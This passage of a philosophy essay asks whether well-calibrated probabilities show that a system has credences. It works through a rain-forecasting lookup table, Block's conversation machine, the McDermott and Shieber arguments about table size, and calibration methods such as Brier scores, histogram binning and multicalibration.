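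If credences are defined in terms of preferences, no experiment can count against the link between them. But then anything with orderly enough preferences has credences, and people's preferences mostly aren't orderly enough. The rain machine's preferences are much more orderly than its maker's, so by the strict definition it has credences about rain and she has none. That is a poor result for a definition meant to make our ordinary talk of how confident people are more precise. Under a looser definition both would have credences, but the machine would still fit the definition better.

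The choices also do not determine a single set of credences without an assumption about how credences lead to choices. Zynda argues in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* that preferences that fit a probability representation also fit one in which the degrees of belief break the laws of probability. The machine's ticket-buying illustrates this. On the usual description, its credence is 0.75 in rain and 0.25 in a dry day, and it values a one-dollar ticket at its credence. Suppose instead that its credences are the squares of these numbers, and that it values a ticket at the square root of its credence. Its credences are then 0.5625 in rain and 0.0625 in a dry day, which add up to only 0.625, although the probabilities of rain and no rain should add up to 1. On both descriptions, the machine pays up to 75 cents for a ticket on rain and up to 25 cents for one on a dry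 day.

If the numbers are only labels for a pattern of choices, the squared version is a silly way of writing the same thing, and the behaviourist loses nothing. But anyone who thinks the machine really is 75% confident, and not 56%, needs some fact about it other than its choices, since both numbers fit those. Zynda concludes that being representable as having probabilities is not necessarily the same as having them.

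The behaviourist could still reply that a real preference is a state of mind and that the robot arm only goes through the motions of choosing. Meacham and Weisberg allow that one might understand preference in this way. That would exclude the machine, but it would also make preferences as hard to observe as credences. The original appeal of watching someone choose between two eggs was that anybody could see which one he named.

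### If credences are inner states

On the mentalist view the rain machine has no credences, but the reason must lie in the role its states play rather than the material it is made of. Keeling and Street explain that talk of credences in language models already presupposes that different physical things, such as neurons and a digital computer, can realise the same mental state.

The machine does seem to have inner states that could be credences. Goldstein and Levinstein draw several conditions from theories of mental representation, including that a system has internal states that carry information about the world and that these states help cause its behavior. When all three signs are present, the machine's switches select the row for that combination. Rain follows the resulting state 86% of the time, compared with 30% overall. The same state determines every number displayed, every ticket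 bought and every umbrella taken. An argument that the machine has no credences therefore needs to explain why this state isn't a high credence in rain.

The best reply, I think most mentalists would agree, is that the selected row records which signs are present, not how likely rain is.

In the table above, falling pressure with dark cloud gives 0.75, and so does dark cloud with a south wind. The forecaster is equally confident of rain in both cases, and that confidence affects what she says, what she bets and whether she takes an umbrella. The machine's two rows share only the number she wrote in them, and a misprint in one would not affect the other. The machine has no state that corresponds to being 75% confident of rain, whichever evidence led to it.

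The same lack shows up when her wishes change. Suppose she buys an expensive suit, and getting soaked becomes eight times as bad as carrying an umbrella. An umbrella is now worth taking whenever the probability of rain is above one in eight. When the pressure is falling and the western sky is clear, she is no more confident of rain than she was last week, but she takes the umbrella. The robot arm leaves it behind until somebody rewrites the column, or adds a switch for the suit and a second set of entries.

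This is a better reason to deny that the machine has credences than its simplicity, but it assumes that a credence is a single state that underlies many different acts. A more generous mentalist could count any of the rows marked 0.75 as a way of being 75% confident. It is also uncertain whether people have such a state. Meacham and Weisberg themselves favour treating credence as a theoretical notion that grew out of everyday talk of confidence, and they think it will take serious work in psychology to find out what credences are and whether the notion is sound. If people turn out to have no such state, lacking one would not distinguish the machine from its maker.

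### If credences depend on the best interpretation

An interpretivist who looks only at behaviour has good reason to say that the machine has credences, because everything it does makes sense if it is 75% confident of rain and dislikes getting wet. Daniel Dennett, the philosopher whose version of interpretivism is best known, adds that such an interpretation should help us predict behaviour better than we could without it. We treat people as having beliefs because that lets us predict much of what they do. We don't treat a lectern as having beliefs, because we can predict its behaviour just as well by treating it as a physical object.

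By this standard, there is a stronger case that the bigger table has credences, even though both tables work in exactly the same way. You can predict what the 27-row machine will do by reading the relevant row. Nobody can read through 3.5 billion rows, but anyone who knows a little about the weather can predict that the bigger machine will buy the ticket on a morning when most of the signs point to rain.

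Dennett would not be much troubled by an odd verdict about a far-fetched machine. In *Get Real* (1994), a set of replies to his critics, he explains why he doesn't take Blockheads seriously. He asks whether a creature exactly like a shark, but born to a cow, would be a shark, and thinks a biologist would be right to take the question for a joke. Physicists would care just as little whether to call something a magnet if it attracted iron but lacked a magnet's internal structure. If they ever found such a thing, they would have more important questions than what to call it. This is a reasonable response to a machine that could never exist, but it doesn't help with the rain table, which anyone could make in an afternoon.

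Dennett's other reply does apply to it. He argues that a navigator who looks up his position in a book of tables is not mindless, since he had the sense to take the hard calculations to sea already done. If we learned that Oscar Wilde lay awake composing witticisms and memorised them for later use, we might be disappointed in him, but they would still be his witticisms. So if we discover that something finds its answers in a giant table, we should not conclude that no intelligent agent is at work, though we may be unsure who the agent is. That seems right about the forecaster, who may work out her 27 rows in January and use them all year. The credence is still hers when she reads 0.75 off the display and reaches for her coat. But the reply attributes the intelligence to an agent behind the table, so it gives no reason to think that the machine is confident of anything while she is away.

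Dennett also concedes that a brain full of sawdust could not sustain beliefs, because a believer needs internal structure, with parts that can change state and so revise what it believes. He calls this necessity "serious", meaning that if he ever found a plausible believer without such structure, it would refute his whole theory of mind.

Whether the rain machine satisfies this condition depends on what counts as revision. The switches select different rows, but the entries don't change. If the climate changed so that rain followed falling pressure and dark cloud on only one morning in five, the display would still show 0.75 a year later, though the forecaster would have noticed the change by then.

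She could build that into the table too, by adding switches for what she observed the day before and whether it rained. Yesterday could have gone in 27 × 2 = 54 ways, so the table needs 54 × 27 = 1,458 rows. With two past days it needs 78,732. If she includes enough past days and fills in the rows as a good learner would, the machine's forecasts will shift with experience, although no entry in the table ever changes. An interpretivist who requires only that the answers be revised has to accept that this machine has credences. One who also requires a change in the machine's internal contents can deny this, but is then no longer judging by behaviour alone.

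## Small tables and rules that are calibrated without knowledge

The rain table had 27 rows because the forecaster wanted a number for every combination of signs, but one row would have been enough for calibration. It rains on 30% of days where she lives, so a card that reads "30%" every morning is calibrated as long as the climate stays the same. Block's machine needs a sensible reply to anything a judge could type, and a single absurd reply would show that it lacks the capacity. Calibration is much easier to achieve because it depends only on averages over many answers.

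### A table with one row

In their survey *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out that always predicting the average is perfectly calibrated, and so is predicting the true probability in each case. The Brier score, which dates from 1950, can distinguish the two. It counts rain as 1 and a dry day as 0 and averages the squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. The card's penalty is 0.7² = 0.49 on a rainy day and 0.3² = 0.09 on a dry day. With rain on 30% of days, its average is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21.

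Suppose a second forecaster says 50% on half the days and 10% on the rest, and rain follows in exactly those proportions. It still rains on 30% of days. Her penalty is 0.25 on every 50% day, wet or dry. On the 10% days it averages 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. Her score is the average of the two, 0.17.

The standard way to explain the difference comes from Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, who divided the score into three parts:

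Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the squared gap between the probability the forecaster gave and the frequency of rain on the days she gave it, averaged over all days. Despite the name, a high value is bad, and a calibrated forecaster has 0. Resolution is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the overall frequency of rain. Uncertainty is the overall frequency of rain times the frequency of dry days, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and does not depend on the forecasts.

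| Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 50% on half the days, 10% on the rest | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 60% and 20% on those same days | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 50% every day | 0.04 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The forecaster in the third row is always ten points too high, so she isn't calibrated, but she still beats the card. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives an example with a much wider gap, in which dry and rainy days strictly alternate. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25, while one who says 10% before each dry day and 90% before each rainy day is not calibrated but scores 0.01.

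Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, describe forecasting as two tasks, sorting days into bins and labelling each bin with a number. Calibration depends only on the labels, while knowledge of the weather shows in the sorting. They conclude that experts should be tested by the Brier score rather than by calibration alone. The card puts every day in one bin, and its label is correct because someone counted rainy days, which requires no other knowledge of the weather.

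This matters for inferring credences from calibration, because some tests make the average easy to guess. In Kadavath and colleagues' True/False test, half the proposed answers were right, so a card reading "50%" would have been perfectly calibrated. But the card couldn't have matched the model's success in telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Correcting a score afterwards

Engineers often have a program that ranks cases well but gives them inaccurate probabilities. Suppose a bank's model gives each loan applicant a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for applicants who are more likely to default. It ranks applicants well, but its scores are too high. An engineer can correct them with histogram binning, which Bianca Zadrozny and Charles Elkan introduced in 2001. She takes 1,000 old loans that weren't used to train the model and whose outcomes the bank knows. She sorts them by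 score, divides them into ten groups of 100 and counts the defaults in each. In the eighth group, say, the scores run from 0.62 to 0.71, and 40 of the 100 borrowers defaulted. Whenever the model gives a new applicant a score in that range, the program reports a 40% chance of default.

A table with ten rows fixes this. If new applicants resemble the old ones, its numbers are roughly calibrated, though with 100 loans behind each row, a frequency of 40% could easily be off by five points. More loans would reduce this error. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the trade-off in choosing the number of rows. More rows preserve useful distinctions between applicants but leave less data for each row. A table with a row for each old loan would fit the past perfectly but do badly on new applicants.

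Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, prove that the method works for any model, however bad, and any population, provided that the old and new cases come independently from the same source. If the model's scores were random numbers, about the same share of borrowers would have defaulted in every group, so all ten rows would hold roughly the bank's overall default rate. The table would then repeat the one-row card ten times and still be calibrated. Gupta and Ramdas also report that any method that guarantees calibration for every population has to draw its answers from a discrete list, which means dividing the cases into bins and giving one number per bin.

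The 40% in the row is the default rate among a hundred other borrowers, and it need not be anyone's credence. It isn't the model's, because the model still computes 0.66 for the applicant, as it did before the engineer built the table, so any confidence it has that the applicant will default hasn't changed. The engineer could adopt 40% as her own credence if she read the row, but a program can fill in all ten rows without anybody reading them.

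The model and the table together give higher numbers to riskier applicants, so one could argue that the credence belongs to the pair. But all of that sorting comes from the model, and the table supplies only the calibration. Zhu and Ebert point out, in a guide to checking weather forecasts, that statistical correction can in principle always enforce reliability but cannot improve resolution. So if the pair has credences, the evidence for them is the model's ability to separate good risks from bad, which it had before the correction. Conversely, a badly calibrated system may have credences, as overconfident people do.

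Other corrections are even smaller than a ten-row table. Platt scaling passes the model's score through an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers. Temperature scaling, which is common for neural networks, divides the network's final scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities. A well-chosen number can make an overconfident network much better calibrated, even though it contains no information about any particular case.

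### A forecaster who is calibrated whatever happens

The card and the bank's table both depend on the future resembling the past. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster can do without this assumption. Their method of choosing forecasts makes the calibration error as small as one likes in the long run, on any sequence of rainy and dry days, even one that an opponent designs to make the forecaster fail. The forecaster needs to know only the weather on earlier days. According to Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, several journals rejected the paper without review because the result "cannot be true", and it took seven years to appear.

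The journals had some reason for doubt, because the claim is false for any forecaster who follows a fixed rule without randomness. The statisticians Philip Dawid and David Oakes had shown this in the 1980s. Imagine a rainmaker who controls the weather and uses the rule to work out each day's forecast in advance. If the forecast is below 50% he makes it rain, and otherwise he keeps the day dry. It then always rains on days with a forecast of 40%, an error of 60 points, and never rains on days with a forecast of 70%, an error of 70 points. Whatever the rule, every forecast is off by at least 50 points, however long the record.

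The rainmaker's trick works because he knows the exact forecast in advance. Suppose the forecaster instead draws her forecast at random each morning, saying 40% with some probability and 50% otherwise. The rainmaker may know these probabilities, but he must choose the weather before she draws, so he can no longer send rain on the 40% days and sunshine on the 50% days. He can still make every day wet, but then both forecasts will soon prove too low, and she can raise them. If he could see the draw before choosing the weather, his trick would work again.

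Hart's proof treats this as a game between the forecaster and the rainmaker. If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, which may involve chance, she would know the probability of rain each morning and could announce it rounded to the nearest point on a grid. By the law of large numbers, her forecasts would be close to calibrated. She therefore has a good reply to every strategy of the rainmaker. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, covers games with finitely many moves in which players may randomize. In such games, if one player has a good reply to every strategy of the other, she also has a single strategy that is equally good against all of them. The forecaster can therefore choose her strategy without knowing the rainmaker's. Hart shows that a thousand days are enough to guarantee an expected calibration error of at most 10 percentage points.

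The argument shows that such a strategy exists without saying what it is. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Forecast Hedging and Calibration*, give one that anybody could carry out with a notebook. The forecaster uses only the numbers 0%, 10%, 20% and so on to 100%. For each number she keeps a running gap, which is the count of rainy days when she announced it minus the count it implies. Suppose she has announced 40% on 50 days and it rained on 23 of them. 40% implies 20 rainy days, so the gap is +3. She has also announced 50% on 40 days, and it rained on 14 instead of 20, so that gap is −6.

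If some number has a gap of zero, she announces it. Otherwise she looks for two neighbouring numbers where it has rained too often after the lower one and too rarely after the higher one, as with 40% and 50% here. Such a pair always exists, because the gap at 0% can't be negative and the gap at 100% can't be positive. She then picks between the two at random, with probabilities that make the average gap zero. Here she announces 40% with probability 2/3 and 50% with probability 1/3, since 2/3 × 3 − 1/3 × 6 = 0.

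She tries to keep the sum of the squared gaps from growing quickly. If she always said 40%, the rainmaker could send rain and raise that gap from 3 to 3.6, which adds 3.96 to the sum. If she always said 50%, he could keep the day dry and add 6.25. When she randomizes between the two, the sum rises on average by 0.72 if it rains and by 0.59 if it doesn't. Foster and Hart prove that a slight variant, which uses average errors instead of total gaps, brings the expected calibration error on this grid down to at most 5 percentage points in the long run.

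Nothing in the notebook is about tomorrow. Foster and Hart remark that "forecasting" is the wrong word for the procedure and suggest "backcasting", because the procedure only keeps the past record from getting worse. If a machine ran it and had credences equal to its forecasts, its confidence in rain on this day would be 40% or 50% depending on a random draw, with the same evidence in both cases. That would be very odd. It is more natural to say that the machine uses a record of its own past errors to choose a number.

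However, the theorem does not explain why a language model is calibrated on a test. The procedure works only because the forecaster finds out each evening whether it rained. Nobody tells a language model after each question whether it was right, so it can't use its past errors to adjust later answers. The card and the bank's table don't need daily reports, but someone had to consult a record of outcomes to make them. The procedure, the card and the table all get their calibration from information about past outcomes, without needing an opinion about the next case.

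### What stronger tests demand

Calibration began as what *Panprediction* (2025) calls a "basic sanity check" for forecasts, and researchers have since proposed much harder tests. The simplest addition is to require resolution as well, which rules out the card but not the rain table. If someone checked all three signs every morning, the rain table would have a resolution of about 0.08 and a Brier score of about 0.13, better than any forecaster in the comparison above.

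A second kind of test checks calibration within groups. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, were worried about cases like mortgage lending. Suppose that 40% of the people in a poor district would repay a mortgage, and a lender gives each of them a 40% probability of repaying. This is perfectly calibrated for the district, but the residents who would almost certainly repay can't get a loan. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore require calibration within every group in a large collection at once, including overlapping groups, which they call multicalibration. The collection might contain every group that a short test on the applicant's data can pick out, such as people over forty with a steady job and no debts.

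A table can meet this demand if it has enough rows. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) describes a simple method for a handful of fixed groups: run a separate copy of a calibrated procedure for each way the groups can overlap. Three signs of rain, each present or absent, need eight copies of the notebook. Suppose the weather follows the percentages the forecaster used for her rain table, so that it rains on 86% of mornings with all three signs. A notebook that is calibrated on those mornings has to end up giving a number near 86%, because any other number it used often would not match how often it rained. The eight notebooks would therefore end up, within the limits of their grid, with the numbers she worked out using Bayes' rule.

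These notebooks started with no information about the weather, but after some years their tallies record how often rain follows each combination of signs, so it would be misleading to call them ignorant. Like the rows of the rain table, though, they are not connected to one another. If the barometer became faulty, each notebook's tallies would have to adjust separately, using only the mornings recorded in it.

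The number of copies doubles with each new group, so twenty groups need more than a million. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues avoid this with a method that starts from a crude predictor and repairs it. The method finds a group whose forecasts are off, shifts them by the right amount, and repeats until no group in the collection is off by more than a set tolerance. The result is a list of corrections, such as adding eight points if the applicant has a steady job and the current forecast is between 30% and 40%. They prove that the list can stay short however complicated the truth about the applicants is. Its length depends on how hard it is to test who belongs to a group, the size of the smallest group, and the tolerance. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that the guarantee of such methods covers only groups that someone put in the collection.

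Multicalibration is also possible against a rainmaker. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* proves that it is strictly harder than plain calibration. Over T days, the smallest total error a forecaster can guarantee grows roughly as T^(2/3), while slightly slower growth is possible for plain calibration. The error per day still shrinks towards zero.

Foster and Vohra's 2011 survey describes a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni that covers any test that compares forecasts with outcomes and reaches a verdict after a fixed number of days. If such a test almost always passes someone who knows the true probabilities, then a forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the weather can pass it just as reliably by randomizing. One way around the theorem is to keep the record going forever and to examine the forecasts that the algorithm would have made if the weather had been different. The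 examiner would then be testing something closer to a strong profile than a weak one.

Passing may also take an enormous amount of computation. The survey describes a test by Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra in which the sequence of outcomes encodes a large number followed by its factors. The test is quick to run, but a forecaster without knowledge of the source can be sure of passing only by factoring large numbers, a problem so hard that much of cryptography relies on its difficulty.

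Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, arrange tests of a prediction program by how much the examiner may see. They imagine a medical board that receives patients' files, each with either the real outcome or one drawn at random using the program's own probability for that patient. The program passes if the board can't tell the real outcomes from the drawn ones. At the first level the board sees only files and outcomes, at the second it also sees the program's probabilities, at the third it may ask for the program's prediction on any patient it can think of, and at the fourth it may read the code. The second level is almost the same as multicalibration. Gopalan and Hu explain calibration itself in these terms and trace the idea of such tests back to the Turing test.

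The higher levels are more demanding. Dwork and colleagues show that, if certain computing problems are hard, a program may have to be vastly more complex than the tests it passes. Yet even the board that reads the code is checking whether the probabilities fit the outcomes. How the program computes them matters only if it helps the board find a misfit. A table that held the true probability for every possible patient would pass at all four levels, but it would be hard to make because nobody knows those probabilities and, when the files are detailed enough, almost every patient needs a separate row.

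## How large an exhaustive table is and where its entries come from

The number of rows is also the most common complaint about Block's conversation machine, which needs a separate entry for every course a conversation could take. Even if the judge could choose from only ten remarks at each turn, far fewer than a real judge has, the programmers would have to write 10 replies for her first turn, 100 for her second and 1,000 for her third.

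### Counting the entries

Block raises the complaint himself. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words. Block supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of them make sense and that an hour's test takes 100 sentences. That allows 10^1500 different strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, calculated in his blog post *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008) that a table would need 7.6 × 10^585 entries even if it covered only conversations of twenty ten-word remarks in Basic English, a simplified form of the language with 850 words.

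The computer scientist Drew McDermott made a more careful count. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, allows the judge 500 characters per turn. With 95 characters to choose from, counting the space, she could type about 7 × 10^988 different remarks. Nearly all of these are gibberish, so he restricts her to the 10,000 commonest English words plus a few invented words and punctuation marks. That leaves about 3.3 × 10^367 remarks, each of which needs a reply, and this is only one turn. For comparison, the observable universe has room for about 2 × 10^185 cubes one Planck length across, a length so small that physicists doubt whether anything smaller could store information. For a test with 50 exchanges, McDermott puts the whole tree at about 10^17,500 nodes. (Fifty factors of 10^367 actually make 10^18,350, but neither tree could exist.)

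The entries would also have to include the timing of each keystroke, because a judge would notice if Aunt Bertha divided 40,803 by 203 as quickly as she added 347 and 702.

Programmers could shrink the tree with tricks. Suppose the judge says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. An exhaustive tree needs a separate branch for every name he might have given, though the branches are otherwise identical. If the machine can store the name in a slot, one branch will do for all of them. Block hopes that such tricks might make his machine physically possible, especially if it only has to imitate someone who rambles and doesn't listen. McDermott refuses to allow them. Nobody has shown that a short list of tricks would shrink the tree much, and a programmer who adds enough of them is doing ordinary AI research. Even with the name slot, the machine no longer just retrieves ready-made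 replies, because many different replies depend on one stored name.

Block's main reply to the complaint is that a merely conceivable machine is enough to refute a claim about what intelligence is. He adds that the claim also fails as a law of psychology. A world with room for the machine would need different physics, but people there could have exactly our psychology, and the machine would still be a counterexample.

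### How long a table could keep talking

Someone testing an actual machine asks instead whether it could be a table. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, calculates how long a test must be before no table that fits in the universe could pass it.

Written English carries about one bit of information per character, the same as a coin toss, because the text so far often makes the next letter easy to guess. So a conversation of 100 characters can go in roughly 2^100 ways, and a table that covers them all needs at least 2^100 bits. Each further character doubles the number of possible conversations.

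Shieber then estimates how many bits the universe could hold:

1. The smallest region that could store a bit is about 10^-35 metres across, so a cubic metre holds at most 10^105 bits.
2. The universe is about 15 billion years old. A cube 15 billion light years wide has a volume of about 10^79 cubic metres.
3. Multiplying the two gives 10^184 bits, which he generously rounds up to 10^200.
4. 10^200 is a little less than 2^670, so the largest possible table covers about 670 characters, or 140 words.

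At a normal speaking rate of 200 words a minute, that is less than a minute of talk. The programmers need to prepare only for what the judge types, so the limit might be a little over a minute if the machine does half the talking. The limit depends little on how many bits the universe can hold. Even with 10^1200 bits, it would be under five minutes.

Block suggested that matter in some part of the universe might be infinitely divisible. The tapes could then fit inside a human head, and creatures the size of electrons might agree to do the recording. Shieber replies that current physics rules this out. According to work on quantum gravity, a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, whatever the matter inside is made of. This lowers the estimate for the whole universe to about 10^120 bits.

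The limit is shorter if the machine has to fetch its answers. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber recalculates the first estimate as 36.6 seconds. No signal travels faster than light, so in a 36.6-second test the machine can't use memory more than 36.6 light-seconds away. A table that fits within that distance covers only about 27 seconds. Repeating the calculation with the smaller table changes the answer very little, and the age of the universe no longer matters. With the surface-area limit, the answer falls to about 18 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile that stored a trillion bits in every cubic centimetre would cover 5.6 seconds, or about nineteen words. Shieber concludes that the limit is too short for anything worth calling a Turing test. His blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) gives the limit as "no more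 than a few seconds".

A judge asks only some of the questions she could ask, and a table of the answers to those would be very small. Shieber therefore needs a way to infer from the questions asked to those not asked. He compares this to throwing darts at random at a black board with a red patch of unknown size. If 75 of 100 darts land on red, the patch is very unlikely to cover less than half the board. Likewise, if a system could reply sensibly to fewer than half of all possible sequences of remarks, the chance that it would handle three-quarters of 100 randomly chosen sequences is less than 1 in 500. With 1,000 sequences, the chance is less than 1 in 10^27. A table that covered half of the possibilities would be as impossible in practice as one that covered them all.

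So a long test on which the judge may ask anything is strong evidence that the system is not an exhaustive table. It isn't proof, since a system could be astronomically lucky, and it doesn't establish that the system has a mind. Shieber claims only to have answered the objection from memorizing machines, and he leaves room for other objections. But the inference from calibration to credences isn't meant as a proof either. It only has to rule out serious alternative explanations, and an exhaustive table is not one when a system gives good probabilities on any subject, in any wording, for an hour.

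### Defining large tables out of the way

Some people have tried to defend the behavioural definition of intelligence by limiting the size of the machine. Dowe and Hajek (1997) proposed one such limit in *A computational extension to the Turing Test*. As McDermott describes it, they require a program of reasonable size, so that it must compress its information about the world. Block's machine would fail this requirement.

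With twenty signs of rain, the rain table needs 3.5 billion rows, while a program that uses Bayes' rule needs 41 percentages: one for how often it rains, and two for each sign. With 300 signs, the program needs 601 percentages and the table about 10^143 rows, more than the universe could hold. The program compresses the table by using the same percentage for falling pressure in every forecast that depends on the pressure. Small size is not enough by itself, though, because the card that reads "30%" every morning is smaller than either of them and doesn't distinguish wet mornings from dry ones.

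Block considers a similar amendment, which he credits to Dennett, that defines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly "in a way that averts exponential explosion of search". The idea comes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, who thought intelligence consisted largely in not having to search through every possibility.

Block answers that adopting the amendment already concedes his point, since it includes a condition on what happens inside the machine. He also finds the amendment ambiguous. If it requires a system to avoid exponential growth altogether, humans may fail, because our minds may use methods that work only on problems as short as the ones we meet. If it requires a system only to delay that growth for long enough, a cleverly shortened version of his machine may pass.

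Shieber's calculation weakens the second half of this dilemma, because a purely exhaustive table can't postpone the explosion for even a few minutes. Block would have to rely on the tricks, and a table with enough tricks may no longer be plainly unintelligent. Block also objects that the amendment is ad hoc and that other counterexamples would get around it. He imagines a computer that predicts a person's replies by calculating the path of every particle in her body. It can carry on for another hour by solving the same equations, so there is no explosion, yet he thinks it arguably isn't intelligent. He says the same of a machine that works out a person's replies from a theory of her psychology, but Shieber reports that Block later said this went too far. The particle example is much less convincing than the table. Shieber denies that the amendment is ad hoc. He restates it as a limit on storage,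 which makes it a precise way of requiring that the system has not memorized its answers.

For credences, the concession matters more than the dilemma, because anyone who adds a size limit to the inference from calibration has agreed that well-calibrated probabilities are not enough to show that a system has credences.

### A table the size of a benchmark

The size argument works only if the tester can ask anything. Most evidence of calibration comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions and need far smaller tables. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 true-or-false claims. A whole-number percentage takes seven bits to store, so the answers take 8,750 bytes. The machine could recognise each claim by an eight-byte code computed from its wording, which adds 80,000 bytes. The whole table takes about 90 kilobytes, less than most phone photographs.

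It would also be easy to give this table a convincing record. Suppose 5,000 of the claims are true. Someone with the answer key divides the claims into ten groups of 1,000. She puts 50 true claims in the first group and stores 5% for each claim in it. She puts 150 in the second and stores 15%, and so on up to 950 in the last, with 95%. The table's calibration error is 0. Its Brier score is about 0.17, against 0.25 for answering 50% every time, so it also has some resolution. Nobody could tell it from a knowledgeable and suitably modest forecaster by the scores alone.

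Doubling the number of questions in a benchmark only doubles the size of its lookup table, whereas each extra character in an open conversation doubles the size of an exhaustive table. Shieber describes the conversational version of the benchmark table as a "cooked demo", in which the questioner keeps to topics that the programmers have prepared. The transcript looks impressive to an outsider, who can't tell that the questions weren't freely chosen. A published benchmark can have the same effect even if nobody intends it, because a language model has far more than 90 kilobytes of storage and may have been trained on the questions and their answers.

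Testers usually respond by writing new questions after the engineers have finished the system. This rules out the 10,000-row table, but a larger table could still cover a narrow subject. For example, 10,000 cities and 200 countries give two million claims of the form "this city is the capital of that country", and the answers take up less than two megabytes. But if a tester can pick any thirty of these claims and ask how likely it is that all thirty are true, there are more than 10^150 possible sets, too many for any table to hold. A device could still store the two million separate probabilities and multiply the thirty it needs, with some adjustment for claims that exclude one another. The size argument doesn't rule out this device, because it calculates most of its answers. To decide whether it has credences, one would have to look at how it works.

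### Turning a program into a table

So far the entries have come from people, either Block's programmers or someone with an answer key. McDermott thinks this picture has misled philosophers. If an actor takes the test in Aunt Bertha's name, that is cheating, because the judge is talking to the actor. If a huge crowd of tiny actors each write a reply to one thing the judge might type next, and the machine sends whichever reply fits, the judge is still talking to actors, with a short delay. The actors could then work two turns ahead, then three, until they have written the whole tree before the test begins. McDermott finds no point in this series at which the judge stops talking to the actors, so he disqualifies any table that people have written and looks for another way to make one.

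Suppose that scientists have written a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind and that the program really has beliefs. (McDermott leaves conscious experience out of it.) The program has a store of facts, one of which is that her husband's name is Herb. At each turn it reads the judge's remark, works out a reply from the stored facts, adds anything new to the store and waits for the next remark. A second program can then turn this one into a table:

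1. It sets a limit of one hour, so that there can be only so many turns.
2. It replaces the instruction to read a remark with a separate branch for every remark the judge could type.
3. In each branch the remark and the stored facts are now fixed, so it carries out the whole calculation in advance. The branch then contains only an instruction to print a certain reply and an updated store of facts.
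4. It does the same for the next turn within each branch, and goes on until the hour has run out in all of them.
5. It rearranges the branches into one long list, which pairs each possible series of remarks with the reply to print.

The list is an exhaustive table. Compilers, which prepare software to run on a particular machine, use small-scale versions of these steps to make it run faster. No step changes the program's replies or takes any intelligence. By the end, the store of facts has disappeared, and the name Herb appears instead in an enormous number of separate replies, covering all the ways the judge might come to ask about Aunt Bertha's husband.

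McDermott finds no plausible step at which the program stops being intelligent. He concludes that anyone who grants mental states to the original program should grant them to the table too. One can avoid this conclusion by denying that any program could have mental states. But then Block's table is unnecessary, because a program that passed the test would lack a mind with or without a table.

### Whether a credence survives

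The rain machine is small enough to show what each step removes. Suppose the original is a program that has the forecaster's seven percentages. It calculates the probability of rain, stores it in one place, *p*, and uses *p* for every decision. The table below follows a morning when the pressure is falling, the western sky is dark and nobody has checked the wind.

| Version | What the machine does |
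|---|---|
| Original program | Multiplies 3/7 × 2 × 3.5 = 3, sets *p* to 0.75, compares *p* with the ticket price and with the umbrella threshold of 0.25 |
| Separate branch for each of the 27 switch settings | Goes to the branch for this setting and does the same calculation there |
| Probabilities calculated in advance | Goes to the branch, sets *p* to 0.75 and makes the same comparisons |
| Decisions calculated in advance | Goes to the branch, buys a ticket at any price up to 75 cents and takes the umbrella |

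All four versions make the same decisions every morning. In the first three, *p* affects both the ticket and the umbrella, so an engineer who changed it to 0.10 would change both decisions. The last version has no *p*. A mentalist who takes a credence to be a single state behind many decisions can therefore answer McDermott's question by saying that if the program had a credence, it lost it in the last step.

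The program also becomes harder to correct one step earlier, in the third version. If the forecaster learns that her percentage for falling pressure on rainy days is wrong, she can correct one number in the original program, which changes the forecast for the 18 settings in which someone has checked the pressure. In the third version, she has to correct 18 numbers.

If an engineer converted the 27 branches one at a time, *p* would still stop mattering by the end, even if no single conversion made the difference. A man who loses his hairs one by one likewise ends up bald. The same objection applies to McDermott's series of actors, since a recording made a thousand years ago differs from a live conversation even if no extra second of delay turns one into the other.

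McDermott can reply that the table still has states that correspond to the program's. The table is 75% confident of rain whenever it is at a row that came from a *p* of 0.75. Defining Aunt Bertha's beliefs this way would take an unimaginably long but finite list of rows. He calls this "behaviorist heaven" because it would make possible the definitions that behaviourists never managed to complete. A behaviourist about credence can accept such a definition, but it groups the rows by what the machine does at each one, and the mentalist wanted something that causes the machine to do it.

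McDermott's argument is therefore a bigger problem for Block than for the mentalist about credence. Block says that intelligence needs a certain richness of processing but can't say how much, so he can't identify the step at which there is too little.

Looking things up does not by itself explain the loss. The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson compare Block's machine to someone who can find a square root only in a table, and so doesn't fully understand what a square root is. McDermott objects that this treats the part of the machine that does the looking up as if it were a person, when the mind, if there is one, belongs to the whole system. People also store many answers. Most adults know by heart that 7 × 8 = 56, and they don't believe it any less because they haven't worked it out.

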